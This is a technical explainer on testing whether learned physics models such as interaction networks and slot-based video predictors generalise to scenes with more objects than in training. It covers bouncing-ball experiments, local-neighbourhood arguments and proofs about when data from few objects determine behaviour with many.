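# Testing whether a predictive model has learned physics by giving it more objects than it was trained on

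## What is the test, and what is it meant to reveal?

To test what a machine-learning model has learned about physics, researchers sometimes train it to predict scenes in which a few objects interact, then measure how well it predicts scenes with more objects, without further training. The test is meant to distinguish a model that has learned something like the rules of motion and collision from one that has fitted the kind of scene it was trained on, even when both do equally well on ordinary tests.

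### The four-ball case

*Relational Neural Expectation Maximization* (van Steenkiste, Greff and colleagues, 2018) gives a clear example of the test. The researchers train a model on 50,000 simulated videos of four balls bouncing off one another and off the edges of the image. Each video has 30 frames, and each frame is a 64 by 64 grid of black or white pixels. The balls start at random positions with random velocities, and bigger balls are heavier. The model's task, in both training and testing, is to predict the next frame. The researchers then test it, without further training, on videos with six, seven or eight balls. The image size and the way the balls collide stay the same.

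A predictive model like this one outputs the next states or frames of a scene from earlier ones. The training count is the number of objects in each training scene, here four, and the test count is the number in each test scene, here six to eight.

A single prediction covers only the next frame. To predict further ahead, researchers repeatedly feed the model's output back in as its next input, producing a longer prediction called a rollout. In one comparison, van Steenkiste and colleagues gave their model five real frames and had it predict the next ten from its own output. Errors matter much more in a rollout than in a single prediction because they can compound. If the model puts a ball slightly off course in one frame, the ball may miss a collision a few frames later, and from then on two balls are in the wrong place.

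To predict video, a model has to infer from the pixels where the balls are and how they are moving, then predict their motion forward in time. The part that predicts the motion is called the dynamics model. *A Compositional Object-Based Approach to Learning Physical Dynamics* (Chang, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) argues for keeping the two tasks separate, so that a change in how objects look need not affect the physics. The distinction also matters for interpreting failures. If a model merges two touching balls into one blob, the error occurs before the dynamics model is involved, and crowded scenes create more opportunities for this error.

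Models also differ in how they represent a scene. *Learning Visual Predictive Models of Physics for Playing Billiards*, a 2015 paper on a simulated billiard table, contrasts two approaches. A frame-centric model takes in the image of the whole table and predicts everything at once. An object-centric model keeps a separate representation for each object; the paper's version takes a glimpse centred on one ball, predicts that ball's motion, and then does the same for the next. Many object-centric models store the objects in slots, which are interchangeable vectors (lists of numbers), ideally one per object. According to *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the slots are usually extracted by an autoencoder, a network that learns by compressing an image and reconstructing it, without anyone labelling the objects. The 2018 model works similarly. It had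 five slot-like vectors during most of its four-ball training, and van Steenkiste and colleagues could raise the number to eight for the crowded videos without retraining because the same network processes every vector.

No training video contains six balls, so the test videos are out-of-distribution, meaning they fall outside the range of cases the training data covered. A new four-ball video with unfamiliar starting positions falls within that range. More training data helps with new cases within the range, but *Grid-to-Graph* (2021) points out that it does not in general help with cases outside it. A million four-ball videos, for example, still include no eight-ball video. The same paper says a model can handle out-of-distribution cases if they follow the same rules of composition as the training cases and the model has learned the parts and the rules. An eight-ball scene follows the same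 rules because it contains familiar balls and collisions in an unfamiliar number. Handling new combinations of familiar parts by reusing what was learned about the parts is called compositional generalisation, or "combinatorial generalisation" in much of the literature.

### From a score to a conclusion about physics

In the four-ball videos, a ball travels in a straight line until it touches a wall or another ball, and then the masses and velocities determine the rebound. The same rule holds with eight balls, so a model whose computations are equivalent to it should still predict the motion well.

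But four-ball videos have other regularities that a model could exploit. A ball usually has a certain amount of free space ahead of it, collisions happen at a typical rate, and three balls rarely meet in one corner. A model that relies on regularities like these can score very well on new four-ball videos, so testing it on more of them won't reveal that reliance. With eight balls, the regularities change and the model's predictions should get worse.

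Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) stated the inference in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* before anyone had tried it on learned simulators of bouncing balls. They imagined a network that predicts the paths of several balls in a box. They wrote that if the network "has actually learned something like Newtonian mechanics", it should at a minimum handle different numbers of differently shaped objects, and boxes of other shapes, sizes and orientations with respect to gravity.

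The test assumes that a model that has learned the law should cope with more balls. Failure is then evidence that the model hasn't learned the law, but a model may pass for other reasons. For a pass to be informative, we must also assume that a model without the law would probably fail. A pass multiplies the odds that the model has learned the law by P(pass | law) / P(pass | no law). If models without the law pass nearly as often, this ratio is close to one and we learn very little from the test. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer depends on which shortcuts the training scenes allow and what the designers built into the model.

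### What counts as coping

Crowded scenes are harder to predict because they have more collisions, and each collision magnifies any small error the model has already made. The error will therefore normally rise with the number of balls, even for a model that has learned approximately the right rule, so a raw error on eight balls is hard to interpret without something to compare it with.

Van Steenkiste and colleagues reported each model's error relative to a baseline that repeats the current frame. The baseline also does worse when more balls are moving, which they say roughly cancels the added difficulty, so perfect extrapolation would leave the relative score unchanged. The cancellation may not be exact, because the baseline's errors come from balls moving while a good simulator's errors come mostly from balls colliding, and these errors need not grow at the same rate.

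A stricter comparison uses two models of the same design, one trained on four balls and the other on eight, and tests both on eight. The first model's error is the transfer error, E(4→8), and the second's is the within-count error, E(8→8). If the two are close, the change in number has added almost no error, even if both errors are large. If the transfer error is much larger, a model of this design can learn to predict eight-ball scenes but did not learn how from four-ball scenes. This comparison requires a second training run for every test count.

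The choice of which moments to score also matters, because balls spend most of their time moving in straight lines. In the simulations in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics* (Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), each ball collided on less than 1% of the time steps. A model that only extended straight lines would get nearly all single-step predictions right without having learned anything about how objects affect each other. Van Steenkiste and colleagues therefore report both the ordinary error and the error for only the balls in collision at that moment.

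### Where the idea comes from

The idea that physical knowledge is knowledge about objects draws heavily on research on infants. Spelke (1990) concluded that infants divide what they see into units that move as connected wholes, move separately from one another, and tend to act on each other only on contact. Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, named these principles cohesion, continuity and contact, and assigned them to one of a handful of "core systems" on which later knowledge builds. None of these principles specifies a number of objects, but infants can represent only about three objects at a time, and adults can attend to only three or four that move separately. So even in people, having a rule is different from being able to apply it to many objects at once.

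*Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposed a more mechanical account, in which people predict physical events with an "intuitive physics engine", a rough mental counterpart of the software that moves objects in video games. The engine represents a scene as objects with shapes, masses and velocities, and applies simple physical rules over one short interval after another, which is a rollout as defined above. Such an engine isn't tied to a particular number of objects. In the paper's first experiment, 13 people judged whether 60 towers of ten blocks would fall. Their average judgements correlated at 0.92 with the predictions of a noisy simulation, but only at 0.64 with those of exact physics. It is still disputed whether people predict events this way. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* cites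 recent experiments in which people seemed to rely on a good-enough but rather inflexible shortcut.

Lake and colleagues turned this picture of the mind into a challenge for neural networks. Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016) had already tried something close to it in *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*. They trained networks to judge from an image whether a tower of two, three or four blocks would fall, then repeated the training with either the three-block or the four-block towers left out. On the missing height, the networks did worse than a network trained on every height, but about as well as people. Only the four-block case tested the networks on more objects than they had seen in training, because three blocks falls between two heights they had seen. Lake and colleagues counted this as generalisation "in limited ways" and said that nobody had yet taken up the bouncing-ball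 challenge.

In the same year, Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues published interaction networks, which they trained on six balls and tested on three, six and nine, and Chang and colleagues published the Neural Physics Engine, which they trained on three to five balls and tested on six to eight. Both models received the true state of every object, so neither had to interpret images.

Two years later, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) gave the broader research goal its best-known statement in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, where they argued that combinatorial generalisation "must be a top priority for AI". They defined an inductive bias as whatever leads a learning algorithm to prefer one solution over another independently of the data. A relational inductive bias constrains how the algorithm treats objects and their interactions. The four-ball problem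 shows why they thought such constraints important. The general law and the four-ball shortcut may fit the training videos equally well, so the choice between them has to depend on something other than the videos. Their evidence included the finding that learned simulators had transferred to physical systems with double or half the number of objects.

The test has not become routine since. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) found that developers had evaluated several recent object-centric world models (predictive models that an agent uses to plan its actions) only in-distribution. In their own experiments, the researchers change the appearance and shape of objects, the background and the dynamics, but they leave scenes with more objects to future work.

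### Three claims that a pass can support

When researchers report that a model "generalises to more objects", they may mean that the model accepts more objects as input, predicts their behaviour accurately, or has learned general physical structure. These claims need very different evidence.

Acceptance means only that the model can run with more objects than it was trained on. This depends on the model's design, so one can usually establish it without looking at the predictions. A network with one fixed set of inputs for each of four balls cannot take a fifth. A model that reads whole images accepts more balls without any change, because eight fit into the same 64 by 64 pixels as four. A slot-based model accepts more objects if it has enough slots.

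The experiments measure accuracy, which a model can lack even if it accepts any number of objects. Chang and colleagues compared their model with two simpler networks that also accepted six, seven or eight balls as input, but whose rollouts diverged wildly from the true motion towards the end of 50 steps. Their own model also drifted, but more slowly. Bouncing balls are a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow, so every imperfect simulator eventually diverges from the true motion. A claim of accuracy therefore means little without the number of objects tested, the rollout length and a standard of comparison.

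The claim about general structure covers much more than the scenes in the test. Lake and colleagues listed the number of objects alongside their shape, the box and the direction of gravity, and added harder cases such as towers of blocks. A count test varies the number of objects but may hold everything else on that list fixed. A model could learn exactly how discs of a few sizes rebound from one another in a rectangular box, predict eight discs just as well, and still be useless for a ball rolling down a slope. Chang and colleagues set gravity and friction to zero in all their experiments, so even a perfect score on eight balls would not have shown whether the model could learn either.

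## Why is adding objects a harder test than changing their positions or colours?

Moving the balls in a four-ball scene changes the values of a model's input variables, while adding a ball introduces more variables and more ways for the balls to affect each other. For a model that processes the whole scene at once, every larger scene is therefore a new kind of input. The test is easier for a model that processes each ball with its neighbours, because much of a larger scene is made up of small groups of balls like those in the training scenes.

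### How fast the possibilities grow

In two dimensions, a ball's state has four variables, two for position and two for velocity. To count possible scenes, suppose we sort each ball's states into 100 coarse bins, such as 25 regions of the box times four directions of travel.

| | Four balls | Eight balls | n balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 16 | 32 | 4n |
| Pairs of balls | 6 | 28 | n(n−1)/2 |
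| Groups of three | 4 | 56 | n(n−1)(n−2)/6 |
| Coarse joint states | 10^8 | 10^16 | 100^n |

Doubling the number of balls squares the number of joint states. Chang and colleagues generated 50,000 trajectories of 60 time steps for each number of balls, or three million moments. If the balls are interchangeable, four balls have about four million distinct coarse states, and three million moments could in principle cover a good part of them. Eight balls have roughly 200 billion, and the same amount of data could cover only about one in 60,000. Predicting a rebound would require much finer bins, so the real coverage is much worse.

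A model that predicts by looking up the most similar whole scene would therefore struggle with eight balls even if it had trained on eight. If it has trained only on four, it can't look up an eight-ball scene at all, because four-ball training never includes one. A standard remedy for a mismatch between training and test data is to give extra weight to the training examples that most resemble the test cases. That fails here too, because there are no eight-ball examples to weight.

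Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty for robots that arrange cubes. In *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem*, they write that a control program that reads the whole scene "receives a new, out-of-distribution input with every added object".

### New features and new objects

A scene with a new number of objects has probability zero under the training distribution, but so does a scene with a blue square if the training scenes contain only blue circles and red squares. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, use this example to distinguish two kinds of generalisation. Feature-combination generalisation keeps the objects and their relations fixed and recombines the objects' features, as with the blue square. Object-combination generalisation changes the set of objects and relations, as in going from two stacked blocks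 to three.

The blue square requires a model to treat colour and shape separately. The third block requires it to work out how two relations combine, because the middle block of the new stack both rests on a block and holds one up, and no block in a two-block stack does both. Ejaz and Bareinboim also prove that, without further assumptions, data on some combinations of objects are not enough to determine what happens in others.

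Changing the colour of bouncing balls is an especially weak test of physics because colour doesn't affect their motion, and a separate dynamics model may not even receive colour as an input. Changing their positions tests more, since a model may have memorised where things happen in its training box. Chang and colleagues had their model predict velocity instead of position partly to discourage such memorisation.

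Recombining features can still be hard. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, trained systems to answer questions about images of three to six objects, and withheld a fifth of the possible combinations of properties such as shape, size and material. As they cut the number of combinations in the training images, one system's accuracy on the withheld ones fell from 85% to 55%, even though the images still contained three to six objects. Even a system given every object's true properties did notably worse when it had trained on few combinations. So we can't assume that changing the number of objects is always a harder test than changing their features. Kapl and colleagues add that researchers testing whether object-centric models generalise compositionally have typically changed only the number of objects.

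Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025) make a more direct comparison in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*. They measured a model's error in inferring which objects in a simulated scene were interacting, with zero being perfect. When training and test scenes were of the same kind, the error rose from 0.09 for three objects to 0.27 for nine. Combining the nine objects' attributes in new ways raised it only to 0.30, and that increase was smaller than the reported spread in the results of about 0.10. The number of objects mattered much more here than their attributes. But the training and test scenes had the same number of objects in each case, so these errors don't show how a model trained on three objects would do with nine.

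### The scene from one ball's position

When balls interact only on contact, a ball's next movement doesn't depend on another ball on the far side of the box. The counting argument leaves this out because it treats the scene as one indivisible input.

Chang and colleagues' model predicts one ball at a time and takes into account only the other balls whose centres lie within 3.5 ball radii. Each ball has a radius of 60 pixels and moves at most that far per time step, so two balls can get at most two radii closer in one step. Since balls touch when their centres are two radii apart, balls more than four radii apart cannot touch by the next step. Any limit between three and five radii worked about as well.

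They attribute their model's success with six, seven and eight balls to design choices that "transform the testing data distribution to be similar to the training data distribution". Because of the distance limit, the model considers only a small number of balls, however many are in the box. It computes the effect of each neighbour separately, so its basic input is always a pair of balls, and a pair from an eight-ball scene looks much like one from a four-ball scene. It then adds the effects together and uses the sum to predict the ball's change in velocity.

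For a model like this, going from four balls to eight is a much smaller change than it appears from the joint states. Some of the credit for passing the test therefore belongs to the designers, who made the larger scenes resemble the smaller ones before any training.

Their evidence for this explanation is suggestive but incomplete. Without the distance limit, the model's error was about ten times as large, but the limit gave a similar improvement when the number of balls stayed at four. The limit evidently helps the model learn in general, by keeping it from finding spurious links with distant balls, so we can't tell from this comparison how much it helps with extra balls in particular.

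Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment outside physics in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2020). They studied networks that operate on graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, and update each point using the points linked to it. They used one such network, with random weights, to label randomly generated graphs, and trained another to reproduce the labels. This guaranteed that a solution correct for graphs of every size existed.

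The training graphs had 40 to 50 points, with each pair linked with probability 0.3. On larger graphs with the same link probability, each point had more neighbours and the error grew. When the researchers lowered the probability to keep the average number of neighbours constant, the networks did far better on the larger graphs. They then varied the probability on graphs of 100 points, and the error was lowest at 0.15, where each point had about as many neighbours as in training. Most of the increase in error therefore came from the change in the number of neighbours, and much less from the size of the graph.

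In a parallel result for text, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* that a simplified language model trained on short sequences can handle longer ones if each prediction depends on a small, fixed number of earlier words or word fragments. The proof also needs an assumption about how far apart the relevant words can be.

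### What is still new nearby

Eight balls in the same box are more crowded than four. Chang and colleagues kept the box at 800 by 600 pixels, so four balls cover about 9% of it and eight cover about 19%. Each ball shares the box with seven others instead of three, so if each of the others is as likely to be nearby as before, the average number of neighbours rises by a factor of 7/3. The number of possible pairs among the others rises from 3 to 21, so moments when two balls are near the same third ball should become about seven times as common.

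In these moments, a ball may hit two others within a single time step, or a blow may pass along a row of touching balls. A model that has learned how two balls rebound has not necessarily learned how three rebound when they collide together. The model may also have to add up more effects than it did in training. Chang and colleagues trained on three to five balls, so no ball in training had more than four neighbours, while a ball in an eight-ball scene can have up to seven. Adding up the effects encourages the model to treat them as separate contributions, but it was never trained to get a sum of six right.

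The robot experiments show that crowding can hurt performance even when the local task barely changes. Mattes and colleagues trained a system on one to seven cubes, giving it a view of the area around one cube at a time, and had it build stacks of three. It completed at least 92% of its trials with up to twenty cubes, but only 48% with thirty. Its chance of placing the chosen cube on any one attempt stayed between 75% and 84% throughout. But the average number of already placed cubes it knocked out of position per attempt rose from 0.17 with three cubes to 0.64 with thirty. A rival network that processed every object at once failed with two cubes, well within its training range, so we can't tell from this experiment how a competent whole-scene system would have coped with more.

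The local argument also depends on the forces being short-range. Under gravity, every body pulls on every other, so each body in an eight-body scene is subject to seven pulls at every moment, compared with three in the four-body training scenes. A distance limit could remove that difference only by ignoring some of the gravitational forces.

### Measuring local novelty

In a count test, the tester could report how unfamiliar each ball's surroundings are. One simple way is to find K, the largest number of neighbours that any ball had at any moment in training, counting only balls close enough to touch it by the next step. The tester then calculates how often balls have more than K neighbours, as a share of all balls at all moments of the test. A share near zero would mean that the larger scenes mostly repeat familiar neighbourhoods. To separate the effect of crowding from that of number, the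 tester could also double the area of the box along with the number of balls, or put four balls in a box with half the area.

A single unusual pile-up in training can determine K, so a threshold that 99% of training moments fall below may be more useful. Counting neighbours also ignores their speeds and arrangement, and it may not be the best statistic to use. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) lists as an open question which structural statistics control transfer between graphs of different sizes.

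Researchers who simulate materials already use finer measures of novelty than a yes-or-no test. Their models predict the forces on atoms, and they can handle large systems because they divide the total energy into contributions that each depend on one atom's surroundings, as *Extracting Atomic Environments for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) explains. A yes-or-no test works badly for these models because almost all their predictions, including those on widely used benchmarks, fall outside the region spanned by the training points, as *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials* (2021) found. The paper proposes that the density of training data around a new case matters more.

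Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, give each atom a score for how far its surroundings lie from the nearest cluster of training examples. The score correlates with the error in the predicted force and adds only a few percent to the amount of computation. *Active learning strategies for atomic cluster expansion models* (2022) describes how an earlier score of this kind can be used during a simulation to flag atoms whose surroundings differ too much from the training data.

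A similar score for balls would let testers compare errors in familiar and unfamiliar neighbourhoods. If the errors occur mostly in unfamiliar ones, the model has probably failed to extend what it learned to crowded conditions. Large errors in familiar neighbourhoods would suggest that distant balls disturb its predictions. The comparison should use single-step predictions from true states to exclude errors carried over from earlier steps in a rollout.

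## Can data from a few objects settle what happens with many?

When a model fails in unfamiliar neighbourhoods, more training of the same kind may not help. Even a model that predicted every four-ball scene perfectly could be wrong about eight balls, because several different laws could fit all the four-ball scenes and give different predictions for eight.

### Two braking rules that fit the same scenes

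Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that, for a broad class of systems made of objects and relations, data from some scene layouts can't settle what happens in a new one. In their setting, a single rule governs each property of each type of object, so all cars in all scenes follow the same braking rule. For any true set of rules, there is always another set that gives exactly the same probabilities in every observed layout but different ones in the new layout. More data from the observed layouts can't separate the two. Knowing that the same rules apply in every scene doesn't help either, because both sets already have that form.

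Their example is a traffic scene. A car should brake if any signal that controls it says "walk", or if any pedestrian in its path is crossing. With probability 0.2, a random lapse makes the driver do the opposite. The rival rule treats the signals differently: it combines them with exclusive OR, which for two signals is true only when exactly one of them says "walk". When no pedestrian is crossing, the two rules give these probabilities of braking:

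| Signals saying "walk" | Any signal (OR) | Exclusive OR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the observed layout, at most one signal controls each car, so the last row never occurs and the rules are indistinguishable. In the new layout, two signals control one of the cars. When both show "walk", that car brakes with probability 0.8 under one rule and 0.2 under the other.

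Ejaz and Bareinboim also prove when data from one layout are enough. The researcher must know which properties influence which, and no hidden factor may affect both the car's braking and another observed property. Some car in the observed layout must also have received every kind of input that the new car can receive. For example, a new car with one signal and two pedestrians in its path meets this condition if an observed car also had one signal and two pedestrians in its path.

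A car with two signals doesn't meet this condition unless the researcher also assumes a rule for combining the signals, which is called aggregation. If we assume that all that matters is whether at least one signal shows "walk" (a logical OR), we can treat two signals as one, and the one-signal data give an answer of 0.8. But we can't use the one-signal data to check whether that assumption is right.

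Their experiments with neural networks fit this account. They gave the networks the correct graph of influences but not the aggregation rule. Networks trained on the one-signal layout gave poor estimates for the two-signal car, and adding training data from a second layout restored their accuracy.

### Forces that need a fifth ball

The physical counterpart of the two-signal problem is an interaction that involves several objects at once. We can write the total effect on ball i, such as its change in velocity, as a series:

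effect on i = g(x_i) + Σ f(x_i, x_j) + Σ h(x_i, x_j, x_k) + …

Here x_i is the ball's state, including fixed properties such as its mass. The function g gives what the ball would do alone, and f gives the effect of one other ball. The function h gives any effect two other balls have together beyond their separate effects, and later terms do the same for larger groups.

Scenes with n objects can reveal interactions among up to n objects, but none that need more. For example, a five-ball term, which depends on a ball and four others, has no effect in a four-ball scene because each ball has only three others. In an eight-ball scene, each ball has seven others, which form 35 different groups of four. We could therefore add any five-ball term to a correct law without changing its four-ball predictions, while changing its eight-ball predictions as much as we like.

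Such interactions exist in nature. The Axilrod–Teller potential, published in 1943, describes an energy that three atoms have together, beyond the energies of the three pairs:

E = E₀ (1 + 3 cos γ₁ cos γ₂ cos γ₃) / (r₁₂ r₂₃ r₁₃)³

The r's are the distances between the atoms, the γ's are the angles of the triangle they form, and E₀ is a positive constant. In an equilateral triangle, every cosine is 1/2, so the bracket equals 11/8 and the term raises the energy. When the atoms lie in a straight line, the product of the cosines is −1, so the bracket equals −2 and the term lowers the energy. Measurements of isolated pairs of atoms, however precise, would not reveal this term.

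Many physical laws have no such terms. For example, Newtonian gravity between simple spherical bodies is a sum of separate pulls, one for each pair. Pairwise additivity is the assumption that the total effect on an object is the sum of the separate effects of each other object. This assumption removes h and every later term from the series.

Forces also added pair by pair in the simulated worlds where researchers first ran the test. Battaglia and colleagues made their training data by calculating the gravitational force between each pair of bodies and adding up the forces. Their interaction network likewise calculates an effect for each pair and adds up the effects. Its success with more bodies is therefore evidence about worlds where forces add, but little evidence of how it would do where they don't. Battaglia and colleagues mention that the network could take in several influencing objects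 at once, but leave this to future work.

### How a model can mistake gravity for a neighbour effect

Even if pairwise additivity holds, four-ball data can leave a subtler ambiguity. Suppose the true effect on ball i is

g(x_i) + Σ f(x_i, x_j),

where the sum covers the other n − 1 balls. Now add some function c(x_i) to f, and subtract (n − 1)c(x_i) from g. The sum gains c(x_i) once for each other ball, and the change to g cancels this exactly, so every prediction for n balls stays the same. With m balls, the sum gains (m − 1)c(x_i) while g still loses only (n − 1)c(x_i). The prediction is then wrong by (m − n)c(x_i).

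For example, suppose gravity adds 0.3 to each ball's downward speed at every time step. The correct rule puts the 0.3 in g. A mistaken rule could leave gravity out of g and have each of the other balls add 0.1, regardless of position. With four balls, the three others add 0.3, which is correct. With eight, the seven others add 0.7, which is too much by 0.4, as the formula predicts: (8 − 4) × 0.1 = 0.4. Under the mistaken rule, a ball alone in the box would not fall, because there are no others to add to its speed.

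This is the only ambiguity left between pairwise rules that fit all four-ball scenes, provided the scenes are varied enough. If ball j moves while ball i and the other two stay still, two such rules must keep agreeing about ball i, so the difference between their pair effects can't depend on where ball j is. The difference must be a function of x_i alone, c(x_i), and the two versions of g must then differ by −3c(x_i). Pairwise additivity therefore reduces the possible disagreements about eight balls from almost anything to one unknown function.

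There are several ways to remove the remaining ambiguity:

- **Train on two counts.** With five balls, the mistaken gravity rule adds 0.4 instead of 0.3, so some five-ball training scenes would rule it out.
- **Let the number of neighbours vary.** If only nearby balls enter the sum, a ball sometimes has three neighbours and sometimes none. The mistaken rule would make its fall depend on company, and the data would contradict this.
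- **Require the pair effect to vanish at a distance.** The mistaken rule has a ball on the far side of the box adding 0.1, so this requirement forces c to be zero.

A model never fits its training scenes perfectly, and these small errors grow as the number of objects moves away from the training range. Suppose the error is at most ε at each training count. If the model is trained on four and five objects, the error at eight can be as large as 7ε, because the formula extends a straight line through two nearby points. If it is trained on three and five, the error at eight is at most 4ε. A wider spread of training counts therefore helps, even if the largest count stays the same.

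Some early experiments were more exposed to this problem than others. Chang and colleagues had more than one of these protections, because they trained on three to five balls and ignored distant ones. Battaglia and colleagues always trained on six bodies or six balls, and their network calculated an effect of every object on every other. It was partly protected because the part that calculates pair effects received only the two objects' relative positions and velocities and fixed properties such as mass. The function c could therefore depend on a ball's mass, but not on where the ball was or how fast it was moving.

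They also tried penalising the size of the pair effects during training, and report that this improved generalisation to different numbers of objects and reduced drift in long rollouts. They suggest that the penalty encouraged the two parts of the network to work more independently.

The algebra above suggests another possible reason, though this is an inference they did not test. The penalty grows with the square of each effect. If the true pair effect f averages zero, adding a constant c raises its average square by c². The mistaken rule then fits the training data no better than the correct one and has a larger penalty, so training should favour the correct one. Bouncing balls come close to this case, because they touch so rarely that the true effect is nearly always zero.

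If the true effects don't average to zero, the penalty favours subtracting their average, which could introduce the error it would otherwise remove. The algebra also applies only loosely to interaction networks, where each effect is a list of 50 numbers that a second network interprets.

### When new combinations are predictable

Several proofs show that a model can predict new combinations of familiar parts, but most keep the number of parts fixed. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) studies processes that produce each part separately and then combine them. Its main example is an image of two simple shapes, which the process draws separately and then overlays.

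They prove that a model that fits the training images perfectly will also be right about every new combination, under four main conditions:

- The model combines the parts in the same way as the real process.
- Each form that a part can take appears somewhere in training.
- The training images vary enough to reveal each part fully, even if one shape sometimes covers another.
- The model's version of each part is known to be correct for at least one training image.

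The proof works by changing one part at a time. The resulting change in the image shows how that part's contribution changes. Adding up these changes gives the whole contribution except for an unknown constant, which the last condition determines.

During training, one of the two shapes always had one of a few standard forms, while the other varied freely. The researchers compared a model that drew the shapes separately with one that drew the whole image at once, scoring both with R², where 1 is perfect and a negative score is worse than always guessing the average image. On images like those in training, the models scored 0.96 and 0.95, respectively. Over all combinations, the separate-shapes model still scored 0.95, but the whole-image model fell to −0.50. When the researchers narrowed the training data so that one shape always hid parts of the other, even the separate-shapes model dropped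 to 0.59.

These experiments did not need the last condition. When the process adds two drawings, adding a constant to one and subtracting it from the other leaves the sum unchanged, as long as there are always two. With a third shape, the constants might no longer cancel. This is another form of the gravity problem, and it doesn't arise in a proof for a fixed number of parts.

In that work, the model received the true properties of each shape. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for models that must find the objects in an image themselves. The part of the model that draws images must draw each slot (the model's representation of one object) separately and add the drawings. The part that reads images must also learn to read new combinations of objects. The researchers train it to do this by combining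 slots from two training images, drawing the combination, and having it recover the slots they used.

The researchers tested these conditions on Slot Attention, a widely used object-centric model, with images of two shapes that never overlapped. The standard version reconstructed images with an R² of 0.99 on familiar combinations and 0.71 on new ones. Summing the drawings in the way the theory requires raised the score on new combinations only to 0.72. When the researchers also trained the reader on mixtures and removed the randomness from its starting slots, the score rose to 0.92. Most of the gain came from reading the images better.

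Both results have limited relevance to physics because they concern how objects combine to form a picture, and the object-centric proof assumes that the objects don't affect each other.

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, relax that restriction. They assume that parts of different objects interact in simpler ways than parts of the same object. In their most general proof, the output is a sum of one arbitrary function for each object, plus terms that multiply at most two variables. These terms let one object change the effect of another, as when a cylinder reflects in a nearby cube. Because the terms have a fixed, simple form, their behaviour in the training range determines their behaviour everywhere else, so new combinations remain predictable.

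Since each extra term involves at most two variables, it can link at most two objects, so this assumption also rules out three-body effects. However, the number of slots stays fixed, and the smooth products in the formula describe collisions poorly, because a tiny change in position can decide whether two balls touch. Brady and colleagues expect the proof to extend to more complex interactions but have not shown this. Their experiments test whether a model separates objects correctly but do not test new combinations.

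### Proofs that cover more objects

In *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, Ahuja and Mansouri (2024) study when a model trained on sequences of up to T items will be right about longer ones. One of their models ignores the order of the items, so we can treat the items as objects in a scene. It calculates a contribution from each item, adds them up, and passes the total through a simple output layer.

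Their proof begins like the one for two shapes. If the model and the true rule agree on all sequences of T items, then their contributions from each item can differ only by a constant C, after allowing for the output layer. But here every item uses the same function, and no other term can cancel the difference. The total difference, T × C, must be zero, so C must be zero. The contributions therefore match exactly, and so do their sums for any number of items. This argument fails for a ball's motion, because the separate function g can cancel the constant.

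They also prove a version in which the output depends on pairs of items, which is closer to a physical interaction. But this version averages the pair effects instead of adding them. For a body under gravity, doubling the number of equal pulls in the same direction doubles the total force but leaves the average unchanged. The theorem applies only when the true rule has the same form as the model, so it doesn't cover gravity directly.

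The proofs also assume unlimited data, a perfect fit, and training data that cover every state an item can be in, or every pair of states in the version with pairs. They also need the model to be limited in what it can express. Ahuja and Mansouri show that if the model can represent any rule that ignores order, training data can't rule out a rule that is correct up to length T but adds a constant to every answer beyond it.

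Interaction networks are more flexible than the models in these proofs because their second network can apply a nonlinear function to the sum of the pair effects. For example, if it squares the sum of two effects a and b, the result includes 2ab, which depends on both neighbours at once. So adding up pair effects inside a network doesn't guarantee that its predictions are pairwise additive.

Ahuja and Mansouri point out that the counterexample shows only that a bad solution exists. It doesn't show that ordinary training would find that solution, and the same caution applies to the traffic theorem and the five-ball term. A network seems unlikely to learn a rule that changes abruptly at the fifth ball. The gravity mistake is more worrying, because it needs only a constant in the wrong place, and nothing in the four-ball data would correct it.

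Ahuja and Mansouri also prove that, if the learner chooses from a finite list of candidate rules that includes the true one, some training length is enough for it to generalize to longer sequences. Intuitively, each candidate that fails on longer sequences must first fail at some length, and training past the largest of these lengths rules them all out. But that length depends on the list, so we can't use the result to determine whether four balls are enough.

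### Covering every local situation

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) generalise the point about familiar neighbourhoods in *AnyGoal*. Even a completely new scene requires no extrapolation if each predicted quantity depends on only a few variables, those variables stay within the range covered in training, and the model has learned each local rule correctly.

Their experiments suggest that the proviso is hard to meet when objects touch. They trained models on recordings of simulated tasks, such as pushing a block to a target, and tested them on new goals that recombined familiar states and actions. Some of the models received the true state of the scene, so they did not have to interpret images. These models planned as well as before or better in tasks that needed only free movement. When tasks depended on contact, they planned worse, and their prediction errors often grew by a factor of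 ten to a thousand. The new goals did not test larger numbers of objects, so this difficulty can arise even when no objects are added. Nam and colleagues leave open when recordings are enough to identify the correct local rules.

For bouncing balls, the condition fails when, for example, a ball in an eight-ball scene touches four others at once. Predicting what happens then requires an assumption such as pairwise additivity.

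A procedure from Ejaz and Bareinboim could help measure how much the data leave undetermined. They train a neural model twice to match the available data, once making its answer to a question about a new scene as low as possible and once making it as high as possible. If the two answers agree, the data and the assumptions settle the question. In one experiment, the training scene had two cars and the new scene had three. The gap between the answers shrank to almost zero for an effect that the data determine according to the theory, and stayed wide for one that they don't determine.

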